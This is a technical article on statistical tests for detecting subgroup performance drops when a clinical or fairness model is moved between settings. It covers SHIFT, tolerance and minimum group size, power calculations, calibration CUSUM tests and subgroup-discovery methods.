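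A feature only slightly related to errors can cause the opposite problem. If X1 = 1 added one percentage point to a person's error rate in the earlier example, the filter would keep X1, given enough data. The overall error rate would rise by 0.6 points, but the rate among people whose X1 and X2 are equal would rise by 12.6 points. An analyst who gets an alarm from the covariate test should therefore check how the group's make-up changed before retraining. SHIFT's second stage, which tests particular variables, may help.

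### People with no counterpart in the source

Both parts of the split require an estimate of how often the model would have been wrong in hospital A for the patients hospital B now treats. That is possible only if hospital A treated similar patients. SHIFT therefore requires overlap, meaning that any combination of features that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Formally, p0(x) > 0 whenever p1(x) > 0, where p0 and p1 are the feature distributions in the source and target. The minimum group size does not guarantee overlap, because a group that is large in both hospitals can include a kind of patient that hospital A never treated.

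Suppose 10% of a group in hospital B are over 90, and hospital A treated nobody over 90. Hospital A's records provide no value of Z0(x) for these patients. If the analyst assumes that the model would always have been right for them in hospital A, rather than always wrong, the covariate part is 10 points lower and the outcome part 10 points higher. The total drop is the same under either assumption, because it depends only on errors that the hospitals observed.

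Chen and Xia (2026) generalize this result in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, proving that the usual measure of outcome shift can take arbitrary values when there is no overlap. More data from the same source would not help. A learned model of Z0 will still give a number for a 95-year-old by extrapolating from younger patients, so there is no automatic warning of the problem.

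Singh and colleagues suggest restricting the target data to the features it shares with the source, and cite Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, whose method addresses the problem for average performance. Cai and colleagues compare outcomes only in a shared population made up mostly of people who are common in both settings. If a kind of person has share p in the source and q in the target, their share of the shared population is proportional to pq / (p + q), which is zero if either p or q is zero. In practice, they weight the records using a classifier trained to tell source records from target records.

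Their method then splits the drop into three steps. The first moves from the source population to the shared one using source error rates, the second switches to target error rates within the shared population, and the third moves to the target population using target error rates. For the heart-failure patients, the formula gives a shared population of 64% younger patients and 36% older patients. The group's error rate rises from 14% to 17.2%, then to 20.8%, then to 28%. Outcome shift, the second step, accounts for 3.6 points, compared with 6 in SHIFT's order and 2 in the reverse order. Restricting the comparison to shared support therefore also changes which patients' outcomes get the most weight, even here, where the populations clearly overlap.

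People in the target with no counterpart in the source affect only the final step, from the shared population to the target. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. They attributed 17.2 points of the drop in accuracy to the final step and almost nothing to the other two. The near-zero outcome part covered only the ages that both datasets included. Training a new model on more data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

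In another version, the training data covered all ages but had too many young people. The final step was smaller, at 5.2 points, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. If the source and target have no kinds of people in common, the method does not work.

Chen and Xia propose a measure of outcome shift that does not require overlap. It pairs people in the source with people in the target, usually with similar features, and measures how much their outcomes differ. But a patient over 90 might be paired with one in their eighties, so part of the measured difference could be due to age rather than the change of hospital.

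Restricting the target to shared support has a further drawback for a subgroup test. The test leaves out people without a counterpart, so it can never detect a loss of accuracy among them, and they may well be the patients for whom the model is least reliable. Cai and colleagues' method still counts these people in the total drop. Hospital B can measure the model's current error rate for its patients over 90 directly, but without comparable patients from hospital A, it cannot tell whether that rate has risen.

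## Choosing the smallest drop and the smallest group that matter

The result of a test for either covariate shift or outcome shift depends on the tolerance and the minimum group size. Analysts need both limits because a large dataset makes even trivial changes detectable. Suppose a model's accuracy for a group of patients falls from 85% to 84.5%, which is one extra mistake per 200 patients, and the analyst tests at the 5% level with a tolerance of zero. With 1,000 patients from the group in each dataset, the test detects the drop about 9% of the time. With 100,000 in each, it detects the drop about 93% of the time.

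When a test searches many groups, accuracy almost never stays exactly the same in all of them. With no tolerance for small drops and no minimum group size, the null hypothesis is therefore nearly always false, and a test with enough data will reject it. Singh and colleagues warn that alarms about negligible shifts lead to alarm fatigue, a term from research on hospital monitors, which sound so many unimportant alarms that staff learn to ignore them. They therefore want people who know the setting, such as clinicians, to choose the tolerance and the minimum size before the test.

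They advise that in safety-critical fields like health care, a change of even 1 or 2 percentage points might matter. For the minimum size, they recommend a share large enough that the smallest group has at least 100 records. In their simulations, SHIFT could detect changes with as few as 500 records, where a 5% group has only 25 members, but they do not consider that enough for decent power. Their own studies used these values:

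| Study | Tolerance | Minimum group size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations comparing SHIFT's first-stage tests with other methods | 0 points | 5% |
| Simulation with outcome shift only | 5 points | 5% |
| Simulation with covariate shift only | 2 points | 5% |
| Health insurance coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 5 points | 5% |
| Readmission, academic hospital to safety-net hospital | 2 points | 5% |
| Toxic online comments, other comments to those mentioning women | 5 points | 5% |

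The tolerance was zero in the first row because the competing methods test for any difference. An appendix also lists a tolerance of zero for additional runs of the covariate simulation. Singh and colleagues do not explain why they used a tolerance of 2 points for readmission and 5 points for insurance.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the analyst has test records for 100 group members in each dataset. The observed drop varies by chance around its true value of 10 points. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

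√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.056, or 5.6 points.

A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if the observed drop exceeds the tolerance by 1.645 standard errors, so the observed drop must reach 5 + 1.645 × 5.6 = 14.2 points. With a true drop of 10 points, this happens only about 23% of the time.

For a power of 80%, the number of group members in each dataset must be about

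(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 780.

If the group makes up 5% of the data, the analyst needs about 15,600 test records from each setting. If the analyst uses half of all records to train the models, the total doubles to about 31,200 from each setting.

The same formula gives the figures below, all for a group that starts at 85% accuracy.

| True drop | Tolerance | Power with 100 members in each dataset | Members needed in each for 80% power | Test records needed in each if the group is 5% |
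|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | 81% | 98 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 0 points | 55% | 195 | 3,900 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 41% | 305 | 6,100 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 23% | 780 | 15,600 |
| 2 points | 0 points | 10% | 4,150 | 83,000 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 7% | 16,600 | 332,000 |

Power depends on how far the drop exceeds the tolerance, and halving that excess roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A minimum group size of 100 people is about right for catching a 20-point drop with a tolerance of 5 points. It is far too low for the changes of 1 or 2 points that Singh and colleagues say might matter in health care. A hospital that sets its tolerance at 1 point will rarely detect a 2-point drop in a group of a few hundred patients.

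Only test records count toward power, and Singh and colleagues do not say whether their 100 records include those used for training. In the insurance study, a group with 5% of the 3,166 source records has 158 members, about 79 of them in the half used for testing. If such a group's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the power would be about 28%, compared with about 59% in the readmission study, which had a more even split of records and a lower tolerance. The groups SHIFT found in these studies were much larger than the minimum size.

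These calculations do not account for error in the learned models, including the model that selects the suspect group. Suppose accuracy has dropped by 10 points for only half of the people selected and has not changed for the rest. The average drop is then 5 points, which equals the tolerance, so the chance of an alarm is 5% however many records the hospital has.

### Margins in medicine

Drug regulators have long faced a similar choice. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets the largest possible margin at the existing drug's entire known effect over placebo. The margin is usually smaller, so that the new drug keeps as much of that effect as clinical judgment requires. The guidance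 also notes that a smaller margin requires a larger trial.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives an example in which past trials put the existing drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 units. A margin of 4 units then preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the benefit. But a percentage alone does not show that the loss is acceptable to patients. To assess that, the draft recommends looking at differences considered clinically irrelevant in earlier trials, and consulting experts or patient representatives.

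A hospital could justify the drop in accuracy it will tolerate by counting the extra errors and considering their consequences. In a group of 1,000 patients, a drop of 5 percentage points means 50 more wrong predictions about readmission. Those errors may matter less if they lead to missed follow-up calls than if they delay treatment.

EMA also says that when a trial cannot feasibly be large enough, researchers should acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate what they set out to show, rather than pick an arbitrary margin that they can achieve. By the same reasoning, a hospital with too few records should report low power instead of choosing a tolerance that makes the calculation look better.

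In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, so a small trial usually fails to show that the drug is good enough. SHIFT's null hypothesis is the opposite, that any drop is small enough to tolerate, so a small dataset usually produces no alarm. A hospital that wanted evidence of safety would have to reverse SHIFT's hypotheses. With 100 group members in each dataset, the reversed test would rule out a 5-point drop only about 26% of the time, even if the group's accuracy stayed at 85%.

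Regulators do not yet seem to have a comparable convention for medical AI. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 warns that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time" and says that manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* adds that validation must explicitly look for performance differences between subpopulations. Neither recommendation sets a figure for an unacceptable drop or for the smallest group to check.

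In late 2025, the FDA was still collecting ideas on how to measure the real-world performance of AI medical devices (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). In August 2026, it asked for comments on monitoring again, this time for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### Why the limits must come first

The analyst must fix both limits before seeing any error rates. Suppose a hospital chooses a tolerance of 5 points, then finds that the lower confidence bound for one group's drop is 3 points. Lowering the tolerance to 2 would produce an alarm. The evidence that the group lost more than 2 points may be sound, but the alarm would no longer mean that the drop exceeds what the hospital had judged acceptable. Similarly, if the lower bound were 6 points, a manager who wants to keep using the model could avoid an alarm by raising the tolerance to 7.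 EMA strongly discourages changing a margin afterward, because researchers can hardly prove that the results did not influence their choice.

Trying several tolerances can also raise the false-alarm rate. SHIFT uses the tolerance to define the suspect group, so each new value can produce a different group. An analyst who tries ten values and reports only the smallest p-value has tested up to ten groups on the same patients. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests on overlapping groups usually give more similar results than independent tests, which lowers that chance, but it can still be well above 5%.

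The analyst can still safely look at the number of records when choosing a minimum group size, for example to ensure that the smallest group has 100 test records. This requires only a count of patients, which gives no information about the model's errors.

### Certifying a violation or screening for one

After setting a tolerance, an analyst still has to decide how readily to flag a group whose result is close to it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for one. Certification suits formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful, while screening suits early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse than making an unnecessary check.

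The audit uses one dataset and does not compare the model's performance before and after a transfer. For a group named in advance, it measures the gap between the group's average on a performance measure and a reference value. The null hypothesis is that this gap is between zero and the tolerance.

The certification method is constrained empirical likelihood (CEL), which does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. It weights the records so that their average matches a candidate gap. The further the weights have to be from equal, the worse that candidate fits the data. The test statistic is zero if the observed gap is within the tolerance. Otherwise, it measures how badly a gap equal to the tolerance fits the data.

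Tang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by assuming that the true gap equals the tolerance, the case in which false alarms are most likely. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is 5% in that case and approaches zero for any smaller gap. The earlier calculation for 20 patients followed the same principle. CEL also gives a lower confidence bound on the size of the gap.

Their screening tests, split empirical likelihood (SEL) and adjusted split empirical likelihood (ASEL), produce more false alarms. Both divide the group's records into pairs. The differences within pairs average zero regardless of the group's gap, while the sums reflect the gap. Each test starts with a statistic based on the differences. It adds one based on the sums only if an ordinary one-sided test at a looser level, 8% in the simulations, finds that the gap exceeds the tolerance. With these settings, the large-sample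 false-alarm rate is 5% for gaps below the tolerance. At the tolerance, it rises to about 9% for SEL and 12.6% for ASEL.

ASEL's 5% false-alarm rate for gaps below the tolerance comes from the differences within pairs, which contain no information about the gap. According to Tang and colleagues' formulas, ASEL detects a gap two standard errors above the tolerance 74% of the time, compared with 64% for CEL. But an ordinary one-sided test with ASEL's 12.6% false-alarm rate at the tolerance would detect it 80% of the time. A hospital that wants a more sensitive test for one group could instead use an ordinary test with a higher significance level.

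In simulations with a single group of 30 to 1,000 members, CEL kept the false-alarm rate near or below the intended level. In small samples with heavy-tailed or skewed data, it had more power than the usual one-sided t test. ASEL had the most power with skewed data.

Tang and colleagues then simulated audits of 26 separate groups with 1,000 records in total, or about 38 per group. They combined each test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms (the false discovery rate). They set the target rate at 5% and the tolerance at 0.25, and ran 100 audits for each situation.

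| Simulated situation | CEL | SEL | ASEL | t test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audits with at least one false alarm** | | | | |
| Normal data, every gap zero | 0% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| Normal data, every gap at the tolerance | 5% | 27% | 90% | 3% |
| Skewed data, every gap at the tolerance | 5% | 37% | 85% | 0% |
| **Share of violations found** | | | | |
| Normal data, every gap 0.25 above the tolerance | 29% | 32% | 59% | 25% |
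| Skewed data, every gap 0.10 above the tolerance | 60% | 56% | 69% | 28% |

When half the groups in the normal data were 0.25 above the tolerance and the rest were exactly at it, ASEL found 58% of the violations and CEL found 19%. The average share of false alarms was 16% for ASEL and 4% for CEL. Tang and colleagues do not claim that either screening test controls the false discovery rate. Their guarantee for CEL requires a known reference value and groups that do not overlap, but a search for unknown subgroups considers many overlapping ones.

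They also applied the tests to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, they compared the share of Black defendants who reoffended with the share of white defendants who did. The share was higher for Black defendants, so a high score was right more often for them. The 90% lower bounds on the difference were 2.51 percentage points with CEL, 2.09 with SEL and 2.35 with ASEL. With a tolerance of 1 point, CEL certified a violation and both screening tests raised alarms. With a tolerance of 3 points, none of them did. The conclusions were the same at the 95% level.

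The differences were larger in some smaller groups. For Black men under 25, the share who reoffended was at least 7.95 points above the white reference. For white women under 25, CEL put that share at least 15.42 points below the average for all high-scoring defendants. Each figure is a 90% bound for one group alone, with no correction for the number of groups.

The bounds for Black defendants are probably too high, because the calculation treats the white defendants' rate as known. This is valid under Tang and colleagues' theory only if the error in that rate is much smaller than ordinary sampling error, but they estimated the rate from the same dataset. Ignoring such error would be a serious mistake for a hospital comparing two settings. In the earlier example with 100 group members in each dataset, treating hospital A's 85% accuracy as exact would raise the calculated power from 23% to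 31%.

### People in very small groups

An ethical objection to a minimum group size is that it can leave small groups untested. Patients with a rare disease or from a small ethnic minority may never make up 5% of a hospital's records, and a model may serve them badly because it learned from so few people like them. FDA says in its 2025 draft guidance that underrepresentation can both worsen a device's performance for a population and make the poor performance harder to find.

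Singh and colleagues reply that tests without a minimum size cover small groups in principle but have little power to detect changes in them. Removing the minimum would therefore do little to protect these patients. This is a good argument for requiring a minimum number of people, but not a fixed share of the data, because a group of 100 people is 5% of 2,000 test records but 0.1% of 100,000.

Suppose a hospital network has 100,000 test records from each setting, and 1% of patients lose 20 points of accuracy while nobody else's accuracy changes. With a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum group size of 5%, the null hypothesis is true, because even the worst-off 5% lose only 4 points on average. Yet a test of the affected patients alone, with 1,000 records from each setting, would almost certainly detect the drop. A network with this much data should choose a smaller minimum group size.

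A severe drop is also easier to detect than a mild one. If a group's accuracy fell from 85% to 35%, a test with 25 members in each dataset would have about 98% power, provided the analyst named the group in advance. Hospitals can therefore run separate tests on small groups they are worried about, combining several years of records or sharing data with other hospitals to get enough members.

Some groups will still be too small to test. In their analysis of women by race and age, Tang and colleagues left out six groups with fewer than eight members, including Native American women aged 25 to 45 and those over 45. A hospital can review individual errors in such groups by hand, and should list the groups it could not test.

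## Finding a suspect group on one part of the data and testing it on the rest

Suppose 20 independent groups have each lost exactly as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. Testing all of them at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A flexible search examines far more groups than that. With ten yes/no features, a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each feature, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. Many of these overlap, so their results are not independent, but the worst of them will still usually look alarming by chance. A learned model that can combine features in any way has no fixed number of possible groups.

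One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 59,049 groups, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0000008 to be significant. The analyst would then need about 500 group members in each dataset, instead of 98, to detect a 20-point drop with a tolerance of 5 points and 80% power.

Sample splitting removes the need to correct for the number of groups searched. The analyst randomly divides the records from each setting into training data and test data, and uses the training data to learn a detector, which is a yes/no rule for who belongs to the suspect subgroup. The analyst then applies the detector to the test data and tests only the group it marks. Even if the search considered millions of groups, the test records had no influence on which one it chose, so the analyst can treat the group as if a clinician had named it in advance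 and use the ordinary 5% level.

A poor detector does not add false alarms. If the null hypothesis is true, no allowed group has lost more accuracy than the tolerance, so the detector cannot choose one that has. But if the null hypothesis is false, a poor detector can choose the wrong people and miss the drop. The table shows how much this matters when 10% of patients lose 20 points of accuracy and the tolerance is 5 points. Each detector marks 200 people from the 2,000 test records in each setting, and the test compares the marked people's error rates across settings.

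| Share of marked people who are affected | Average drop among marked people | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 97% |
| 50% | 10 points | 35% |
| 25% | 5 points | 5% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 2 points | Under 1% |

Singh and colleagues accept that testing one group instead of all groups may be conservative, in exchange for guarantees that need fewer assumptions and are more reliable in small samples. These guarantees depend on keeping the two parts of the data separate. If one patient's repeated admissions appear in both parts, the test records are not independent of those used to find the group. An analyst who re-splits the data until a test raises an alarm also brings back the original problem.

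### How SHIFT chooses its suspect groups

For outcome shift, the group with the largest exceedance consists of everyone whose expected loss has risen by more than τ, provided they make up a large enough group. SHIFT estimates who these people are. In each setting, it trains a model to predict the outcome from the features, then calculates how often the original model's prediction would be wrong. This gives the estimates Ẑ0(x) and Ẑ1(x), where the hat marks an estimate. The detector marks a person if

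Ẑ1(x) − Ẑ0(x) > τ.

Suppose the original model predicts that a certain kind of patient will not be readmitted, but an estimated 10% of them are readmitted in hospital A and 30% in hospital B. The model's estimated error rate for these patients rises by 20 percentage points, so the detector, with a tolerance of 5 points, marks them. If the model had predicted that they would be readmitted, its estimated error rate would have fallen from 90% to 70%, and the detector would not have marked them.

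Covariate shift is harder, because whether a person adds to a group's drop depends on who else is in the group. In the earlier example with two yes/no features, the model is wrong for 10% of people with X2 = 0 and 30% of people with X2 = 1, and the share of people with X1 = 1 rises from 20% to 80%. The covariate part of the drop is zero for people with X1 = X2 = 0 and for people with X1 = X2 = 1 when each group is taken separately, but the error rate of the two groups combined rises from 14% to 26%.

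In the formula for the exceedance, this dependence comes from the ratio of the group's share of the source to its share of the target. The ratio affects every member's contribution and changes whenever someone joins or leaves. SHIFT therefore fixes the ratio at a trial value, ω (omega), and looks for the best group whose actual ratio equals ω. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this constrained problem into a rule for each person by attaching a price, λ (lambda), to the constraint. The detector marks a person if

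(Ẑ0(x) − λ) × (ω × π̂(x) − 1) ≥ τ.

Here π̂(x) is the estimated density ratio, which measures how much more common a set of features is in the target than in the source. The first factor is positive for people whose source error rate is above λ. The second is positive for people who make up a larger share of the group in the target than in the source. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so the group combines people with high error rates who have become more common and people with low error rates who have become rarer.

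In the example, let ω = 1 and λ = 20%. People with X1 = X2 = 1 are four times as common in the target, so their product is (0.30 − 0.20) × (4 − 1) = 0.30. People with X1 = X2 = 0 are a quarter as common, so their product is (0.10 − 0.20) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.075. Both products exceed a tolerance of 0.05. The products for the other two kinds of people are negative, so the detector marks exactly the people whose X1 and X2 are equal. This group shows the misleading 12-point rise that Singh and colleagues try to prevent by removing features unrelated to the loss.

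Nobody knows the best values of ω and λ in advance, so SHIFT tries a grid of both and keeps the pair whose group has the largest estimated exceedance. Singh and colleagues give the rule with zero on the right-hand side in their main text and with τ in their appendix. The derivation leads to τ, and the two versions agree when τ is zero.

A detector built from such models may be hard to describe, so after the search Singh and colleagues fit a short set of if-then rules that approximates who the detector marks. Their p-value applies to the group the detector marked, which may differ from the group the rules describe.

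### The missing minimum group size

The minimum group size, ε, is part of SHIFT's hypotheses but appears in none of the detector formulas in the main text or appendix. The formulas therefore allow a detector to mark 1% of patients even when the analyst has set a minimum of 5%.

Without a separate check, this could cause false alarms. In the earlier example where 1% of patients lose 20 points, the null hypothesis is true because the worst-off 5% lose only 4 points on average. But if a detector marked exactly the affected patients, the test would be run on a group that had lost 20 points. It would raise an alarm about 30% of the time with 2,000 test records from each setting, and almost always with 100,000. Those patients would have lost more than 5 points, but the analyst had decided not to act on groups that small.

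The groups SHIFT found in the insurance and readmission studies made up 50.6% and 41.8% of the target data, so the gap does not matter there. For the toxic comments, Singh and colleagues interpret an alarm as evidence of a group of at least 5% with a drop of more than 5 points, but they do not report the group's share. An analyst should check the group's share of both datasets before drawing that conclusion.

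If the share is too small, the analyst could ignore the alarm, which can only reduce the number of false alarms. For outcome shift, it is better to enlarge the group during training by adding the people with the next-largest estimated rises until the group reaches the minimum share. In the example, the enlarged group would lose 4 points, and the test would rarely raise an alarm.

### The strong-calibration test

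Before SHIFT, two of its developers, Jean Feng and Alexej Gossmann, worked with colleagues on a calibration test that also combines a learned detector with sample splitting. It checks whether a model is strongly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities are right for every kind of person, and so for every subgroup. The test uses data from only one setting, so it can show that a model is badly calibrated in hospital B, but not whether it was already badly calibrated in hospital A.

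The simplest version looks for predicted risks that are too low by more than the tolerance. A residual is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability. Feng and colleagues fit several models on the training data to predict the residual from a person's features. A large positive predicted residual suggests the original model underestimates that person's risk.

They then sort the people in the test data from the largest predicted residual to the smallest and move down the list, keeping a running total. Each person contributes

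(outcome − predicted risk − tolerance) × predicted residual.

If the model underestimates risk for some group and the residual model has found that group, its members will be near the top of the list. The running total rises over these members, then levels off or falls. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test and often use it to find when an industrial process went wrong. Here, the position of the peak indicates the size of the group instead of a time.

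The table gives an invented example with five patients and an outcome of death within a year.

| Patient | Predicted risk plus tolerance | Predicted residual | Died? | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes | +0.240 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes | +0.140 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | No | −0.060 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | +0.080 | **0.400** |
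| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No | −0.025 | 0.375 |

The peak is 0.40. To find out how unusual that is, the analyst keeps the patients, their order and their predicted residuals, but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, in which each patient dies with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus the tolerance. Repeating this many times shows how high the peak gets when every risk is exactly at the limit. The critical value is the level that only 5% of simulated peaks exceed. In this example, a peak of 0.40 or more has a probability of 3.1%, so the test would raise an alarm. With several residual models, the analyst uses the highest peak from any of them, in the real data and in each simulation, so the critical value accounts for every model and every possible cutoff in the list.

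The false-alarm guarantee is exact for any number of test records, however poor the residual models are. Under the null hypothesis with no minimum group size, nobody's true risk exceeds the predicted risk plus the tolerance. Suppose we draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each patient. The patient dies in the real world if the number is at or below the true risk, and in the simulation if it is at or below the predicted risk plus the tolerance. Anyone who dies in the real world therefore also dies in the simulation. Each death raises the running total, so the simulated peak is always at least as high as the real one, and the real peak exceeds the critical value at most 5% of the time.

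This works because the original model's predictions provide the probabilities for the simulation. SHIFT has no such probabilities because its null hypotheses compare hospital B's error rates with hospital A's true error rates, which are unknown. It has to estimate hospital A's rates, so its guarantee holds only for large samples.

The exact guarantee does not extend to tests with a minimum group size. Feng and colleagues suggest considering only detectors that mark more than a share ε of people. Suppose ε is 5%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the true risk exceeds the predicted risk by 50 points for 4% of patients and equals it for everyone else. The pointwise null hypothesis is true, because fewer than 5% of patients are beyond the tolerance. But a detector that marks those 4% and another 2% marks enough patients to qualify, and its total is positive on average, so with enough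 data the test will raise a false alarm. This happens because some true risks are above the limit used in the simulation, which therefore no longer represents the worst case.

Feng and colleagues also offer a version that tests for risks that are too high or too low. It sorts people by the absolute value of the predicted residual. To keep the guarantee exact, they simulate a statistic that is at least as large as the real one, so this version tends to raise fewer false alarms than the chosen level allows.

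Another version uses cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, four parts and tests each part with residual models trained on the other three. Every record then contributes to both training and testing, which increases power. However, the false-alarm guarantee holds only for large samples, and only if residual models trained on different parts become more alike as the data grow. In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the rate stayed under control even with 100 records.

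In *I-trustworthy Models*, Nguyen and Farahi have since proposed another test of local calibration. It measures calibration error with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two people are.

### How much data to keep for the test

More training records make the detector better, but leave fewer records to test it on. Feng and colleagues prove a lower limit on power that shows how these effects compare. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of training and test records, m the number of candidate residual models, and α the significance level. If one of the candidates learns the residuals well enough, the power is at least

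1 − exp(−n₂ × (S − a/n₁^(r/2) − b × √(log(m(n₂ + 1)/α) / n₂))² / c),

provided that the expression inside the squared brackets is positive. S is the average signal that a perfect detector would find. The next term is the part lost because the detector is imperfect, which shrinks as the training data grow, at a rate that depends on r. The last term covers chance variation and the cost of trying m models. The constants a, b and c depend on the data and the learning methods.

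The last term depends on the number of candidate models only through a logarithm, so trying many kinds of model adds little to it. With 2,000 test records and a 5% significance level, going from 10 models to 100 makes it about 9% larger. Trying different kinds also helps because a model of the same kind as the original may detect few of its errors. When Feng and colleagues tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, other random forests were poor at detecting its errors. A kernel logistic regression, which works differently, found more of them as the data grew.

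The number of test records multiplies the whole expression in the exponent, while extra training records only reduce a term that is already shrinking. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend using just enough training data to get a reasonably accurate residual model and keeping the rest for the test. Their result does not give a particular percentage, because that depends on constants an analyst would not know. Singh and colleagues mostly split their data in half for SHIFT, but they used 20% for training and 80% for testing in one pair of simulations with only 2,000 records per setting.

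### A test of a mortality model

Feng and colleagues applied their test to random forests that predict death within a year, using health records from 2019 to 2022 at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. The forests used 31 demographic variables and the diagnosis codes in each patient's record. In each of 40 repetitions, the researchers randomly chose 250,000 patients to train a forest and 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 records to test it. They tested calibration with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, and considered only the demographic variables to make the results easier to interpret. They ran one test for predicted risks that were too low and another for predicted risks that were too high.

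The test found underestimated risks in up to 100% of repetitions, and little evidence of overestimated risks. Feng and colleagues compared their method with two standard calibration tests and with adaptations of two newer ones that also learn a residual model. One of the newer tests averages over the whole population, which dilutes a problem in a small group. The other sorts people into bins, which can split such a group. In the results section of their 2023 preprint, Feng and colleagues report that their test's rejection rate was more than five times that of the other methods, but in the abstract they report only that power more than doubled. They give no figure in the abstract of the version published in 2024.

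The running total rose sharply and then fell a long way, which suggested that the forest was very poorly calibrated for a small group. Age and the forest's own prediction contributed most to the result. When the researchers plotted calibration by age, they found that the forest underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. The test established only that the forest underestimated some patients' risks. The researchers used plots drawn after the test to describe those patients, so a hospital should confirm the description on new records before changing the model.

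### Searches that return readable rules

Rule-based searches describe a group by explicit conditions, for example people aged 36 to 63 with cholesterol above 235. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) identifies such groups while a model is being trained, then monitors each one for changes in performance. Because the groups are chosen before the new data arrive, the new records cannot influence which groups are tested. But an analyst who monitors hundreds of groups still has to allow for hundreds of chances of a false alarm. The groups identified during training may also not be the ones that lose accuracy later.

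Other methods search the new data itself. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) introduces DiffSub, which looks for a group in which two populations have very different outcomes. A group scores higher if the difference is large and the group covers a large share of both populations, and lower if outcomes within it still depend on other features. The search starts with soft boundaries for each feature, then gradually improves them and sharpens them into a rule. In data on COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, it found that men died much more often than women among non-Black patients with diabetes but without hypertension or cerebrovascular disease.

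Xu and Vreeken also used DiffSub to compare the errors of two models on the same census data. Among people without a doctorate who had medium to high capital gains, a logistic regression misclassified 20% and a gradient boosting model 3%. An analyst could use DiffSub to compare one model's errors in two hospitals, but it would look for somewhat different groups than SHIFT does. DiffSub's measure of difference has no direction, so it could return a group for which the model had improved. The penalty also favors groups whose members have similar error rates. If all members have the same error rate in the source, the covariate part of the drop is zero, so DiffSub would tend to find outcome shift and miss covariate shift.

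DiffSub weighs a group's size against how much the group differs, and it has no strict minimum group size. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* why such a trade-off can mislead. In a simulation, they compared an unusual group that made up 8% of the population with a random 15% of people who were not unusual. They scored each group by multiplying its estimated difference from the overall population by its share of the population. With 30 records from the unusual group, the random group scored higher more than 20% of the time. Multiplying by the group's share gives larger groups an advantage and does not remove the noise in the estimated difference.

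Yang and colleagues' method, AtomSD, lets the user set a minimum group size and looks for the most unusual group that meets it. They assume that the population divides into a limited number of "atoms", regions of the feature space in which everyone has the same distribution of outcomes. They prove that, under this assumption, the best group can always be built from whole atoms plus part of at most one other. The partial atom brings the group up to the minimum size. For outcome shift, adding the people with the next-largest rises in loss does the same. In practice, they learn the atoms with a decision tree and choose among them step by step, because finding the exact best combination can take too much computation.

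In tests on 19 datasets, with minimum group sizes from 50 to 300 records, AtomSD found the most unusual group in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods. The other methods often returned no group large enough. However, AtomSD compares a group with the whole of a single population, so it would need changes to look for a drop in accuracy between two hospitals.

| Method | What it compares | Minimum group size | Evidence for the group it finds |
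|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A model's loss in two settings | In the hypotheses, but not in the detector formulas | p-value, valid in large samples |
| Strong-calibration test | Predicted and true risk in one setting | Optional limit on detectors | Test with an exact false-alarm guarantee for a single split and no minimum size |
| DiffSub | Outcomes in two populations | None, but the score favors larger groups | Readable rule without a p-value |
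| AtomSD | Outcomes in a group and in the whole population | Set by the user | Readable rules with a score on held-out records |

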